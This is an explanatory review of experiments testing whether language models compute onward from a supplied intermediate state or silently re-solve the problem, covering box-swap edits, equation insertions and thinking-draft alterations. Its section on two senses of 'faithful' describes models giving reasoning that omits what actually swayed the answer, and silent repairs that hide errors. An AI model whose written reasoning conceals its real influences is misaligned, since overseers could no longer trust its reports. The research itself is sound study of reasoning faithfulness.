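# Do Fine-Tuned Language Models Continue from a State They Are Given, or Only Reach the Same Answer?

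## What it means to continue from a given state

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. On a task with several steps, it usually writes intermediate results before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model can also continue from working it did not write. For example, a person can type the first half of a solution, or a program can give the model another model's unfinished attempt.

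A model given an intermediate result may compute the remaining steps from it. The model may also ignore that result, solve the problem again from the original question and reach the same answer. The final answer alone doesn't show which happened. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to resume interrupted work without repeating the completed steps, and to a user who corrects one step and expects the later steps to change accordingly.

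Most of the models discussed here have been fine-tuned, meaning that they were trained further after their initial training. Developers call their own sequence of fine-tuning stages post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token. Preference training takes pairs of answers and makes the one a judge preferred more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, and a reward, often based on a program's check of the final answer, makes the successful ones more likely. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) could compare all three because the developers of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, published a checkpoint (a saved copy) after each stage. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that answers correctly gets the same reward whether it used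 an intermediate result or solved the problem again. A training stage can therefore raise accuracy without making the model use the steps more.

### What counts as a state

A state is the intermediate result that, together with the remaining input, determines the rest of the task. In 47 + 38, the state after the units column is a written 5 and a carry of 1. Anyone who has these two digits and the tens column can finish the sum without knowing that the 1 came from 7 + 8. Dalton uses the digits and carries of addition as variables whose correct values the experimenter always knows. In algebra, the state is the current equation. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) defines a state as something that makes later reasoning independent of earlier reasoning. For example, one can get from 2x = 20 to x = 10 whatever operations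 led to 2x = 20. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studies the same idea in its simplest form, using objects that change places. Each action is a permutation, and the state is the product of all the permutations so far.

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the state as whatever the system actually passes forward. They warn that an extracted answer may leave out assumptions that the next step needs, so even a correct intermediate answer can fall short of being a state. For example, a model can make little use of the number 12 from a word problem without information about whether it counts the apples sold or the apples left.

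*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model generating text to a person at a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word each time. Only the whiteboard carries information from one step to the next. On this account, changing the state changes the computation that follows. But the paper defines the state as the entire sequence of tokens, which begins with the user's question. An experimenter who alters one written line therefore changes only part of the state, and the model still has the original question as input.

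### Producing, reporting and reusing

A model produces a state when it computes it from the problem, reports a state when it names it on request, and reuses a state when it computes later steps from one already available. A model can have one of these abilities without another, as Zhang and Lu (2026) found in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* with Qwen3.5, a family of models that accept images as well as text. They showed the models a scene and described two transformations in words, such as a change in the point of view. In separate requests, they then asked the models to name the starting state, to name the final state after both transformations, and to name the final state when the prompt included the correct starting state.

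The 9-billion-parameter model named the starting state correctly in 100 of 160 sequences. It still failed the full transformation in 50 of those 100, but got all 50 right when the prompt included the starting state. The 27-billion-parameter model failed 11 of the 96 sequences where it had named the state correctly, and it also got all of these right when given the state. The 4-billion-parameter model failed 64 of 104, and including the state corrected only 35 of them, so lacking the state was only part of its problem. Zhang and Lu also put the same value into the prompt as an irrelevant entry. This did not reproduce the benefit on questions about spatial relations, which suggests that the value helped because of its role in the prompt.

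A correct report is also weak evidence for another reason. The experiments in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) suggest that models gather the relevant information from the text in parallel once the question makes clear what is relevant, rather than updating a full picture of the situation as they read a list of changes. Such a model can correctly report what a box contains after the fifth change without ever having represented the contents of all the boxes after the fourth.

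### How a state reaches the model

A supplied state is one the model is given rather than one it has just computed. The simplest way to supply it is to write a new prompt that states the problem and the progress so far, then asks the model to finish. The model then starts a new turn with the original problem in its context.

Teacher forcing puts fixed text into the model's own turn, so that the model continues as if it had written that text. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, alter one step of a correct chain of thought, delete everything after it and let the model continue from there. They prefer this to a new turn, which lets the model derive the answer afresh from the question, but their results show that teacher forcing only partly prevents this. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-9B-IT ended with a wrong answer in only 3.9%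 of the altered runs. Jia and Mu class 94.5% as silent bypass, meaning that the model carried on correctly without mentioning the altered step. (The split between silent bypass and open correction depends heavily on the instructions to the judging model, but the 3.9% does not.) Forced text constrains a model much more when the model would struggle to get the answer without it. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in a harder set of multistep arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the runs went wrong.

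The remaining way to give a model a state is to bypass text and copy some activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes each token, from one run into another. Even then, the model can still work out the state for itself instead of continuing from the one it was given. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) transplanted the state of one story about moving objects into a run on another story. When the model could reason in writing before answering, it rebuilt the true state from the second story, which undid the transplant.

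An experimenter can delete the problem and give the model only the state and the remaining steps, which makes re-solving impossible. This tests whether the model can use a state, but not whether it would do so when the problem is still in the prompt, as it usually is in practice.

### A three-swap example

Four boxes in a row hold the letters A, B, C and D. The instructions are to swap the contents of boxes 1 and 2, then of boxes 2 and 3, then of boxes 3 and 4. Suppose an experimenter replaces the state after the second swap with a wrong one, ACBD, and asks the model to continue.

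| Point in the task | True state | Run with the supplied state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ABCD | ABCD |
| After swapping boxes 1 and 2 | BACD | BACD |
| After swapping boxes 2 and 3 | BCAD | ACBD (supplied) |
| After swapping boxes 3 and 4 | BCDA | ACDB |

A continuation is faithful if every later step and the answer follow from the supplied state, even when that state is wrong for the original problem. In this example, a faithful continuation ends at ACDB, the counterfactual target, which is the result that would be right if the supplied state were true. A model that re-solves the problem ends at BCDA.

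If asked where C is, the model will answer "box 2" whether it used the supplied state or ignored it, because C is in box 2 in both final arrangements. The same goes for D in box 3. Asking what is in box 4 does distinguish the two cases, because the model will answer B if it used the state and A if it did not. A test is discriminating when using the supplied state and ignoring it lead to different outputs. In this example, half of the possible questions about single boxes fail that requirement.

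If the model answers C or D for box 4, it has made a mistake, and counting every departure from the true answer as a sign of reuse would misclassify that run. Guessing can also look like reuse. A blind guess has a one in four chance of matching the counterfactual letter for a single box, but only a one in 24 chance of matching the whole counterfactual arrangement, so it is better to ask for the whole arrangement.

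### Why a correct state proves little

Suppose the experimenter supplies the correct state, BCAD, and leaves the starting arrangement and all three swaps in the prompt. Let u be the probability that the model uses the state. When it does not, let p be the probability that it re-solves the problem correctly. If every continuation from the state is free of error, the model gives the expected answer at the rate

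u + (1 − u)p.

With u = 0.1 and p = 0.9, this comes to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. The model gives the expected answer 91% of the time but uses the state only 10% of the time. These numbers are illustrative. Real models also make mistakes when they continue from a state, and a state in the prompt may change how well they re-solve the problem.

Without any state, the same model would score 90%. Supplying one raises the score by u(1 − p), which is only one percentage point here and would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise in most experiments. Dividing the gain by 1 − p gives an estimate of u, but at p = 0.9 an error of one point in the measured gain changes the estimate by ten points. It is much easier to measure u when the model can hardly solve the problem unaided. At p = 0.04, roughly the chance of guessing correctly among the 24 arrangements, a model with u = 0.1 matches about 14% of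 the time and a model with u = 0.9 about 90%.

Giving the model a wrong state directly distinguishes continuing from re-solving, even when the model can solve the problem easily. If ACBD replaces BCAD, with u = 0.1 and p = 0.9 as before, the model continues from the given state to ACDB in 10% of runs and re-solves the problem to reach BCDA in 81%. The other 9% are failed attempts to re-solve, a few of which may reach ACDB by accident.

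Large gains can also be misleading evidence of reuse. Liu and colleagues gave pairs of mathematics problems to four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are smaller models fine-tuned on the output of a larger reasoning model. Success on the second problem averaged 36.2% when the prompt left out the first problem and its solution, and 57.2% when it included the first answer. But the two problems are mathematically separate, so the first answer doesn't help in computing the second. Liu and colleagues point out that the prompts also differed in their instructions. That difference, or the presence of a worked problem, may account for the gain.

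An experiment on reuse therefore needs several controls:

- It should measure accuracy on the same problems without the supplied state, which gives an estimate of p. The conditions matter: a model that must answer at once can only re-solve silently, whereas a model that may write can re-solve on the page, where a scorer can catch it.
- It should supply a wrong but well-formed state. ACBD contains each letter once and could be true. ACCD could not, and a model that rejects it has shown only that it can spot a malformed line.
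- It should score every later step against the counterfactual target. A model may follow the supplied state for one step and then jump back to the true sequence, and it may also reach the expected answer through steps that do not lead there.
- It should put a discriminating question at the end, for which the experimenter has worked out both answers beforehand.

The same standard applies to activations. When Dalton swapped the internal traces of a carry between two addition problems, the swap counted as a success only if the answer became exactly the one that the other carry would produce, with the remaining digits unchanged.

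### When repair is better than following

Repair means returning to the correct steps after being given a wrong state. By the definition above, repair is a failure to continue faithfully, but in many settings users would want it. If a colleague's notes contain an arithmetic error, a model that quietly recomputes the figure is more useful than one that builds on the error.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026), a large experiment with box swaps, explains why models can readily correct some errors but not others. An error in a word problem usually contradicts something in the question, so a capable model can notice it and recompute. A wrong arrangement of boxes, such as ACBD, contradicts nothing nearby, so the model would have to redo every swap from the start to find the error. A model can therefore be good at catching local errors and still rely heavily on a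 written state.

Repair is useful when the state the model was given is wrong, but harmful when that state is right. If the user has corrected the model's third step and the model returns to its own earlier figure, it restores the error. Nadgir and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind in models that they fine-tuned on equations, where closer reliance on the latest written state came with less robustness to disturbance.

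A model can also repair an error openly or silently. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) separates recoveries in which the model names the error from those in which it reaches the right answer without mentioning it. Most of this evidence comes from errors that experimenters planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for silent corrections of models' own mistakes and found none except where the model had probably seen the problem in training. Planted errors may therefore be a poor guide to how often silent repair happens in ordinary use.

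### Two senses of "faithful"

In most writing on chains of thought, "faithful" instead means that the written reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. Suppose a prompt includes a remark that a professor favours option B, and the model switches to B and gives an argument that never mentions the professor. The argument is unfaithful in this sense, but its steps may still follow from one another, and changing one of them might well change the answer. The run that ends at ACDB is a faithful continuation, though it contains no hint that somebody planted the state.

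*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines three properties that a chain of thought can have independently of one another. It is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. A chain can therefore be necessary and still leave out relevant information from the prompt. Tests of reuse are closest to tests of necessity, but they also require the answer to change to a particular predicted value. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave divergent results on the same data, so a percentage for "faithfulness" means little unless the reader knows which property it measures.

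A computation can depend on a state that does not explain how the computation works. For example, a program of the kind that Levy and colleagues describe needs the earlier Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute the next one, 42. Changing the 14 changes the result, but a reader who has only the list still does not know the rule that leads from 14 to 42.

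## Box swaps: changing one written step

Box puzzles like the three-swap example let an experimenter check every line a model writes. In October 2026 Xin, an independent researcher, used them to test 25 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ten are Qwen3 models, with a base model, which has had only its initial training, and a post-trained model at each of five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Six are instruction-tuned Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, and eight are checkpoints of OLMo 2, most of them from partway through its initial training. The 25th appears to be a copy of Qwen3-4B at lower numerical precision. Xin did not fine-tune any of the models on the puzzle.

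### The three conditions and the four outcomes

Each puzzle starts with the letters A to D in four boxes and lists 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 24 swaps. There are 300 puzzles of each length, 1,800 in all. The prompt contains an instruction and three solved examples, in which every line repeats the swap and then gives the whole arrangement. Xin chose this format after small models got almost every step wrong in pilots with five unlabelled boxes.

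Every model met each puzzle in three conditions. In the direct condition it had to give only the final arrangement, which shows how well it can solve the puzzle without writing. In the chain-of-thought condition it wrote every step. In the edited condition the prompt included the first steps of a solution, and Xin put a wrong but possible arrangement in the last of them. The model then continued from the next swap. (Xin calls these steps the model's own chain in one place and the start of a solution in another, so it is unclear whether each model wrote the lines before the edit.)

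A program sorted each edited run into one of four outcomes:

- **Follows the edit:** the later steps and the answer are what the remaining swaps produce from the wrong arrangement. The share of such runs is the follows-edit rate.
- **Repair:** the model returns to the true sequence of arrangements.
- **Other wrong answer:** the model writes readable steps that match neither sequence.
- **Invalid:** the program finds no readable answer.

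The puzzle suits this test because repeating a swap undoes it, so two different arrangements stay different after the same swaps. The sequence continued from the wrong arrangement therefore differs from the true sequence at every later line, and any question about the full arrangement distinguishes them. Many other tasks lack this property. For example, if the last step of a calculation only checks whether a total exceeds 100, a wrong subtotal often leads to the right answer.

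### What the models did with a wrong arrangement

The table gives the outcomes for eight of the models, as percentages of their edited runs. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding and a few rarer outcomes.

| Model | Follows the edit | Repair | Other wrong answer | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 16 | 4 | 77 | 3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, post-trained | 18 | 3 | 55 | 24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | 38 | 5 | 56 | 1 |
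| Qwen3-1.7B, post-trained | 85 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 97 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 29 | 2 | 15 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 72 | 2 | 12 | 13 |

Larger models followed the edit more often in every family. Gemma 3 followed it in 27% of cases at 1 billion parameters, 85% at 4 billion and 98% at 12 billion. Repair never exceeded 6% in any model.

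The small models' low rates come more from errors and unreadable answers than from ignoring the supplied arrangement and solving the puzzle afresh. Qwen3-0.6B mostly lost track of the arrangement. In the runs where it either followed the edit or repaired it, it followed at least four times in five. More than half of Llama 3.2-3B's runs produced no readable answer, so its 29% reflects formatting more than reuse. Larger models were mainly better at carrying an arrangement forward without error.

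Xin counts a model as capable if its unedited steps were correct up to the point of the edit in at least half of the puzzles. Twelve models from the three size series (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3) met this standard. In the direct condition, where models answered without writing steps, these twelve did no better than chance on puzzles with four or more swaps. They gave the right final arrangement 4.1% of the time on average, against 4.2% (one in 24) for guessing. Larger models did better on puzzles with two swaps, where post-trained Qwen3 rose from 9% correct at its smallest size to 58% at its largest.

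Xin attributes the rarity of repair to a model having to redo every earlier swap. That seems too strong, because the line just before the edit still shows the correct arrangement. Applying one swap to that line exposes the error, and applying a second gives the correct next line. Qwen3-14B could solve 58% of the 300 two-swap puzzles without writing, yet it followed the edit in 99.6% of all 1,800 runs, which leaves seven or eight failures. Even if all of those failures were on two-swap puzzles, it would have followed the edit in at least 97% of those puzzles. So at least one model continued from the supplied state even when it could often have re-solved the puzzle.

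The format probably encouraged this. The solved examples show a model how to apply the next swap to the latest arrangement, and none of them corrects an earlier line. A model that could write freely might check the earlier steps.

### Does the measure only track ability?

Across the 25 models, the follows-edit rate correlated at r = 0.99 with step accuracy, the share of unedited runs in which every step up to the point of the edit was correct. Models from different families with similar step accuracy had similar follows-edit rates. For example, post-trained Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3-4B both had a step accuracy of about 94% and a follows-edit rate of 85%.

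This measure might only be a second test of accuracy. To follow an edit, a model must apply every remaining swap correctly, so a model that cannot track boxes will fail even if it always starts from the arrangement it is given.

To control for inability, Xin keeps only the puzzles where the model's own unedited steps were correct up to the edit. The follows-edit rate for post-trained Qwen3-0.6B then rises from 18% to 44%, which confirms that a good part of the low score came from inability. Among the 12 capable models, the rate still increases with size (rank correlation 0.80, p = 0.002). Xin concludes that a small model's answer depends less on its steps than a large model's does, even when the small model gets those steps right.

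The control does not establish this, because it checks the steps before the edit, while following the edit depends on the steps after it. Suppose that a model always uses the latest arrangement and applies each swap correctly with probability a, independently of the others. With r swaps left, it follows the edit at the rate

aʳ.

With ten swaps left, a per-swap accuracy of a = 0.95 gives an apparent reliance of 60%, and a = 0.985 gives 86%. A 3.5-point difference in accuracy becomes a 26-point difference in apparent reliance, though both models use the supplied state every time. The control also compares models on different puzzles, because it keeps nearly all of them for Qwen3-14B but only about a fifth for Qwen3-0.6B, probably the ones with early edits.

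The outcome counts favour the simpler reading. If small models relied less on the written arrangement, they would have to work from the original puzzle, the only other useful source. But they rarely returned to the true sequence. When capable models failed to follow an edit, they mostly produced another wrong sequence, as they would if they slipped in later swaps. A better control would put the correct arrangement at the same step and count how often the model finishes from there, which would measure aʳ directly. Xin generated a fourth, control condition for every puzzle but did not analyse it.

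The objection therefore weakens the claim that reliance itself grows with size. It weakens the finding for the large models much less, because their rates are near 100% and their repairs are near zero. Accuracy alone cannot produce that result, since an accurate model that re-solved the puzzle would reach the true arrangement.

### Base and post-trained models

The same control lets Xin compare Qwen3 before and after post-training. All figures are percentages.

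| Size | Early steps correct, base | Early steps correct, post-trained | Follows edit given correct early steps, base | Follows edit given correct early steps, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 21.6 | 22.5 | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| 1.7B | 53.3 | 93.4 | 58.3 | 86.1 |
| 4B | 96.6 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 91.2 |
| 8B | 97.9 | 88.8 | 93.4 | 94.1 |
| 14B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 99.6 |

At 4 billion parameters and above, the base and post-trained versions differ by less than 3 points. The base models already continued from the written arrangement almost every time, so post-training could not have raised the rate much. It could have lowered the rate, but did not.

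The large gap is at 1.7 billion parameters, where the rate is 0.583 for the base model and 0.861 for the post-trained model. Xin attributes this gap to ability, and the other results support that explanation. In the ordinary chain-of-thought condition, the base model solved 3% of the 24-swap puzzles and the post-trained model solved 45%. But the gap remains under the correct-prefix control, so the control has not removed differences in ability. The comparison therefore cannot show whether post-training at this size also made the model more likely to use the state. It also does not separate the stages of post-training, which Dalton's addition experiments do.

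### Why earlier tests gave a different picture

Xin's result seems to contradict an influential earlier one. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested assistants that Anthropic had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They gave the models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science, general knowledge or everyday reasoning, and found that larger models often depended less on their written reasoning.

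In one test, a mistake was put into a single sentence of the reasoning, and a 175-billion-parameter model continued from there. The score is roughly how often the model's final choice changed, averaged over different positions of the mistake. It was 0.52 on AQuA, which consists of algebra problems, and 0.07 on ARC Easy, which consists of school science questions. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%, while accuracy on ARC Easy was 96% with or without it.

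This test counts any change of answer as a sign of dependence, without checking whether the new answer follows from the planted mistake. In one published example, the mistake led the model to 6%, which was not among the options, and it then chose 4.67%. The mistake clearly affected the choice, even though the model could not choose the answer that followed from it.

To compare model sizes, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, which takes less compute. On seven of the eight sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, answers stayed the same more often when the model was larger or the sum was easier.

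High accuracy both with and without reasoning guarantees a high value for this measure. A model that is right on a share p of the questions without reasoning and a share q with it must give the same correct answer on at least p + q − 1 of them. On ARC Easy, accuracy is 96% in both conditions, so the measure is at least 92%, however closely the model follows the steps it writes. The measure therefore shows that the model could answer without the steps, but not whether it used them. In box puzzles with four or more swaps, p is about 4%, so this problem disappears.

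Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison with three families of openly available fine-tuned models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, and raised a related doubt. Some small models gave the same answer in both conditions because they favoured one letter. To correct for this, the researchers divided the same-answer rate by the rate at which a model picked the same letter after the options were shuffled. Much of the weak models' apparent unfaithfulness disappeared. But the corrected measure followed accuracy closely, with R² = 0.74 against 0.025 before the correction, and the researchers advised against using it to measure faithfulness.

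Xin presents the correlation of 0.99 as a sharper version of this finding, but the two measures track ability in opposite directions. Bentham and colleagues found that more accurate models changed their answers less when they reasoned, and so counted as less faithful. In the box puzzles, more accurate models followed the written state more. The difference comes largely from the tasks. A model can ignore a faulty sentence if it already knows the answer to a science question, but it has to use the written state if it cannot track eight swaps silently. Jia and Mu found a contrast between easy word problems and harder arithmetic that fits this account.

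The box puzzles thus cover only one kind of work, and the evidence from them is still limited. It comes from a single-author preprint that used one synthetic task, one type of edit and models of at most 14 billion parameters. Xin always took the model's most probable next token, so other sampling settings might give other rates. The Qwen3 models also ran with thinking mode off. With it on, a model first writes a long private draft, which gives it much more room to go back and check an earlier line.

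### Wrong steps in thinking drafts

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) covers six open reasoning models, which write a long draft, in which they may revise themselves or try another approach, and then a separate answer section. Four are DeepSeek-R1-Distill models (R1 for short) with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The other two, QwQ and Skywork-OR1, have 32 billion parameters each, and their developers used reinforcement learning to train them. The questions were 198 graduate-level science problems from GPQA and 88 simpler factual questions from MMLU.

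Xiong and colleagues' first measure, intra-draft faithfulness, concerns steps within the draft. They inserted a sentence that restated the answer options wrongly, either by moving each option's text to a different letter or by altering the option the model had originally chosen. The sentence either read like an ordinary check of the options or began with "Wait" and announced a reliable external correction. They placed it early, midway or late in the draft and let the model continue. Another language model then judged whether the draft openly rejected the change or went along with it.

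A run counted as faithful if the model rejected the change and kept its original conclusion, or accepted it and changed its conclusion to match. On GPQA, the average rate ranged from 46% for the smallest model to 58% for QwQ. When the inserted sentence moved the options, models scored 29–46% if it looked like an ordinary check and 40–69% if it announced a correction. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a change of direction makes a model reconsider. But announcing a correction also gave the model a reason to believe the new options, which may explain the difference equally well.

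These rates can't be compared with the follows-edit rate, because open repair counts as success here but as failure to follow in Xin's test. The inserted sentence misquotes the question, which the model can still read in its prompt, so it is not a state in the sense of a half-finished result. In one example, QwQ gave its original answer without mentioning the moved options, which this measure counts as a failure.

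To test the second measure, draft-to-answer faithfulness, Xiong and colleagues changed the draft's conclusion to a wrong option, either with a bare statement or with a plausible argument. They call it consistency when the final answer matches the new conclusion. They also compared the answers a model gave after explaining freely and when it had to answer immediately, and they call agreement between the two draft reliance. The table gives average percentages on GPQA for the three models with the same original base model.

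| Model | Intra-draft faithfulness | Draft reliance | Consistency with the altered conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 57.8 | 67.1 | 40.8 |
| OR1 | 55.9 | 66.8 | 29.9 |
| QwQ | 58.1 | 83.8 | 19.5 |

QwQ has the highest draft reliance and the lowest consistency. Two answers can agree because both follow the draft's conclusion or because both ignore it, and draft reliance doesn't distinguish these cases. Consistency is more informative because it has a definite target. OR1 is R1-32B after further reinforcement learning. Its consistency is 11 points lower than R1-32B's on GPQA and 32 points lower on MMLU, while its intra-draft faithfulness is almost the same. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that post-training can weaken the link between a draft and the answer even where Xin found no weakening between written steps.

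The 7-billion-parameter R1 model was also less likely to follow a bare wrong conclusion when it could explain itself before answering. On GPQA, it gave the matching answer in 77% of runs when it had to answer at once, but in only 23% when it could explain itself first. It evidently used the explanation to work on the problem again.

Changing only the conclusion gives an ambiguous result, however, because the rest of the draft still supports the original answer. A model that rejects the altered line may be relying on the earlier steps, and a model that accepts it may only be copying. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an experiment that separates computing from copying. When correct steps ended in an explicit wrong answer, the model gave that answer in 63% of 500 trials. Without the answer line, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 6% from the question alone, so it could compute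 from the steps but usually copied the stated answer when there was one. Phi-3-mini, a small instruction-tuned model, copied the wrong answer in 47% of 200 trials. Xin's edit avoids this ambiguity because at least one swap always follows the altered line, so a model that only copies the arrangement in that line gives an answer that is wrong under both the original and the altered steps.

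## Equations: inserting a state from another problem

Xin used existing models without further training and changed a line of the text they were given. Nadgir and colleagues instead fine-tuned separate versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model already post-trained to follow instructions, to solve equations. This let them vary how often a model writes down its state and measure how that changes the steps that follow.

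The problems are linear equations, linear equations described in words, quadratics, cubics, and equations containing a product of two brackets. A program generated them so that every solution is a whole number and takes 3 to 12 operations to reach. The researchers trained each version by supervised fine-tuning, usually on 50,000 worked solutions, and then tested it on 1,000 new problems. They ran the whole experiment three times with fresh problems.

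### One equation, two kinds of trace

One of the problems is −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Its worked solution has four operations, and the k = 1 version shows the current equation after each of them.

| Operation | Equation written next at k = 1 |
|---|---|
| Subtract 10 from both sides | −4(2x + 13) = −132 |
| Divide both sides by −4 | 2x + 13 = 33 |
| Subtract 13 from both sides | 2x = 20 |
| Divide both sides by 2 | x = 10 |

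The k = 2 version writes an equation after every second operation, the k = 3 version after every third, and so on up to k = 7. The k = ∞ version writes only the left-hand column and then the answer, 10. Another version answers without any reasoning.

The left-hand column contains no calculated results. Anyone can list those four operations from the original equation, working from the outside in, without calculating −132 or 33. The k = ∞ model therefore still has to do all the arithmetic when it reaches the answer.

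### Why the latest equation is enough

The step from 2x = 20 to x = 10 doesn't depend on what came before, so a model that has learned it in one problem can use it in any other problem that reaches 2x = 20.

Nadgir and colleagues express this with a de Bruijn graph. Each point in the graph is a possible string of c tokens, and each arrow adds a token at the end and drops the first one. For example, with only the symbols 0 and 1 and c = 4, an arrow leads from 0110 to 1101. If the next token depends only on the last c tokens, every solution is a path along these arrows. A model that has learned the arrows can join them into paths that were not in its training data, including longer ones. Writing the equation after every operation keeps c small, because the model never needs tokens from before the last equation.

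This can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, because a graph has far fewer arrows than paths. The researchers trained very small networks from scratch on artificial graphs and found that the number of examples needed grew in proportion to the number of arrows. Some networks could reproduce over 95% of the paths after seeing as few as one in a hundred billion of them.

However, the structure has to be visible in the text. In another experiment, the researchers disguised the sequences by swapping symbols according to a fixed scheme that depended on position. The sequences still followed the same simple graph, but the networks needed as many examples as the much larger graph of disguised sequences would require. They learned the transitions in the disguised text and did not learn the simpler underlying ones.

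### Accuracy with and without written equations

The k = 1 model solved 97.3% of the equations. The k = ∞ model solved 58.7%, hardly more than the 56.4% solved by the model that gave no reasoning. The k = 1 model also saw more text in training because its traces are longer, but it still scored highest in a comparison where it had only 24,536 examples.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, had already offered a reason why steps help. They treat an answer as a choice among N possibilities and derive that the error grows as N^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of independent ways the inputs vary. If the model instead makes n smaller choices, each among m options, the error grows as n·m^(2/d). With d = 4, one choice among 10,000 answers gives an error of 100 in arbitrary units, while four choices, each among ten options, give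 a total of about 13.

A bare list of operations doesn't divide the work this way. After "divide both sides by 2", the k = ∞ model still has as many possible answers as it had at the start.

### Replacing the equation with a foreign one

If a model needs only the latest equation and not the earlier text, it should continue even from an equation that belongs to a different problem. To test this, an experimenter cuts a correct trace at an equation and replaces the next equation with one from another problem. The model succeeds if it solves the inserted equation rather than the original.

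Suppose the trace above has reached "divide both sides by −4". The experimenter replaces 2x + 13 = 33 with −3x − 13 = −28, which comes from the solution to a word problem in the same collection. A model that continues from the inserted equation adds 13, divides by −3 and answers 5, while one that returns to the original problem subtracts 13, divides by 2 and answers 10. The steps differ from the next operation onward, so a scorer can check them as well as the answer.

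The theory predicts that a k = 1 model will answer 5 and that the original problem will have more influence as k increases. This is a demanding prediction because the prompt still contains the original equation, including the line just above the insertion. A model that used that line could detect the switch.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a simpler experiment of this kind, with a number in place of an equation. A model kept a running count over 200 steps. Shortly after step 100, the experimenters added 10 to the count in the model's last line and let it continue. The error persisted in all 20 runs, although with so few runs the true rate could be as low as 83%. When the experimenters supplied an exact reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within one or two steps. The experimenters had instructed the model to carry the previous value forward,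 so the result shows that it depended on the written number, but not that it would do so without that instruction.

### Drift and recovery

Models also make mistakes on their own, and Nadgir and colleagues used these mistakes to see which text a model works from. They checked each written equation in two ways. An equation counts toward anchored accuracy if it follows from the previous written equation and the operations since then. It counts toward cumulative accuracy if it follows from the original equation and all the operations so far, whatever the model wrote in between.

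Suppose a model wrongly writes 2x + 13 = 35 instead of 33, and then subtracts 13. Its next equation could be any of these:

| Next equation | Anchored | Cumulative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x = 22 | Correct | Wrong | Drift |
| 2x = 20 | Wrong | Correct | Recovery |
| 2x = 21 | Wrong | Wrong | Neither |

Drift means that the model continues faithfully from a wrong state, carrying the earlier error forward. Xin's follows-edit rate measures how often this happens with planted errors. In recovery, the model repairs the error.

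Errors mostly led to drift at small k, and recovery became more likely as k increased. This fits the idea that frequent writing makes each equation depend on the one before it, but the evidence is limited for the largest values of k. At k = 7, a model writes its second equation only after 14 operations, and no problem in the set needs more than 12, so drift and recovery can appear only in traces longer than the standard solution.

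Inserted errors also affect general-purpose models. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) put arithmetic errors into partial solutions, which lowered accuracy by 18% on average. Small models were among the worst affected. GPT-4o mini, for example, continued from a wrong intermediate value without flagging it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* found that models recover more often when the error is obvious or when the context contains more evidence for the right answer.

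### Inserting a random operation

Nadgir and colleagues also interrupted the models as they worked. At each step, with a probability p of 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%, a program replaced the model's next operation with a random one. The random operation could add or subtract a number between 1 and 12, or multiply or divide by a number between 2 and 5. It applied to both sides of the equation, so it didn't change the solution.

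In the paper's example, the program inserts "add 5 to both sides" after the first step. The k = 1 model writes −4(2x + 13) + 5 = −127, subtracts 5 and continues to x = 10. It can solve the new equation like any other, so it does not need to recognise the insertion as a mistake.

The table shows the results for 1,000 problems, with the published percentages in the last column converted to counts.

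| Model | p | Correct answers | Correct answers with at least one insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.2 | 333 | 88 |
| k = 1 | 0.3 | 190 | 65 |
| k = ∞ | 0.2 | 473 | 309 |
| k = ∞ | 0.3 | 428 | 340 |

The k = ∞ model, which was far behind on undisturbed problems, is now ahead. Most of the k = 1 model's successes come from problems that received no insertion. At p = 0.2, a problem with six operations has a 0.8⁶, or 26%, chance of receiving none, and the overall chance for the mix of lengths in the test is similar. On that estimate, about 750 problems had an insertion. The k = 1 model solved roughly 12% of these and the k = ∞ model 41%.

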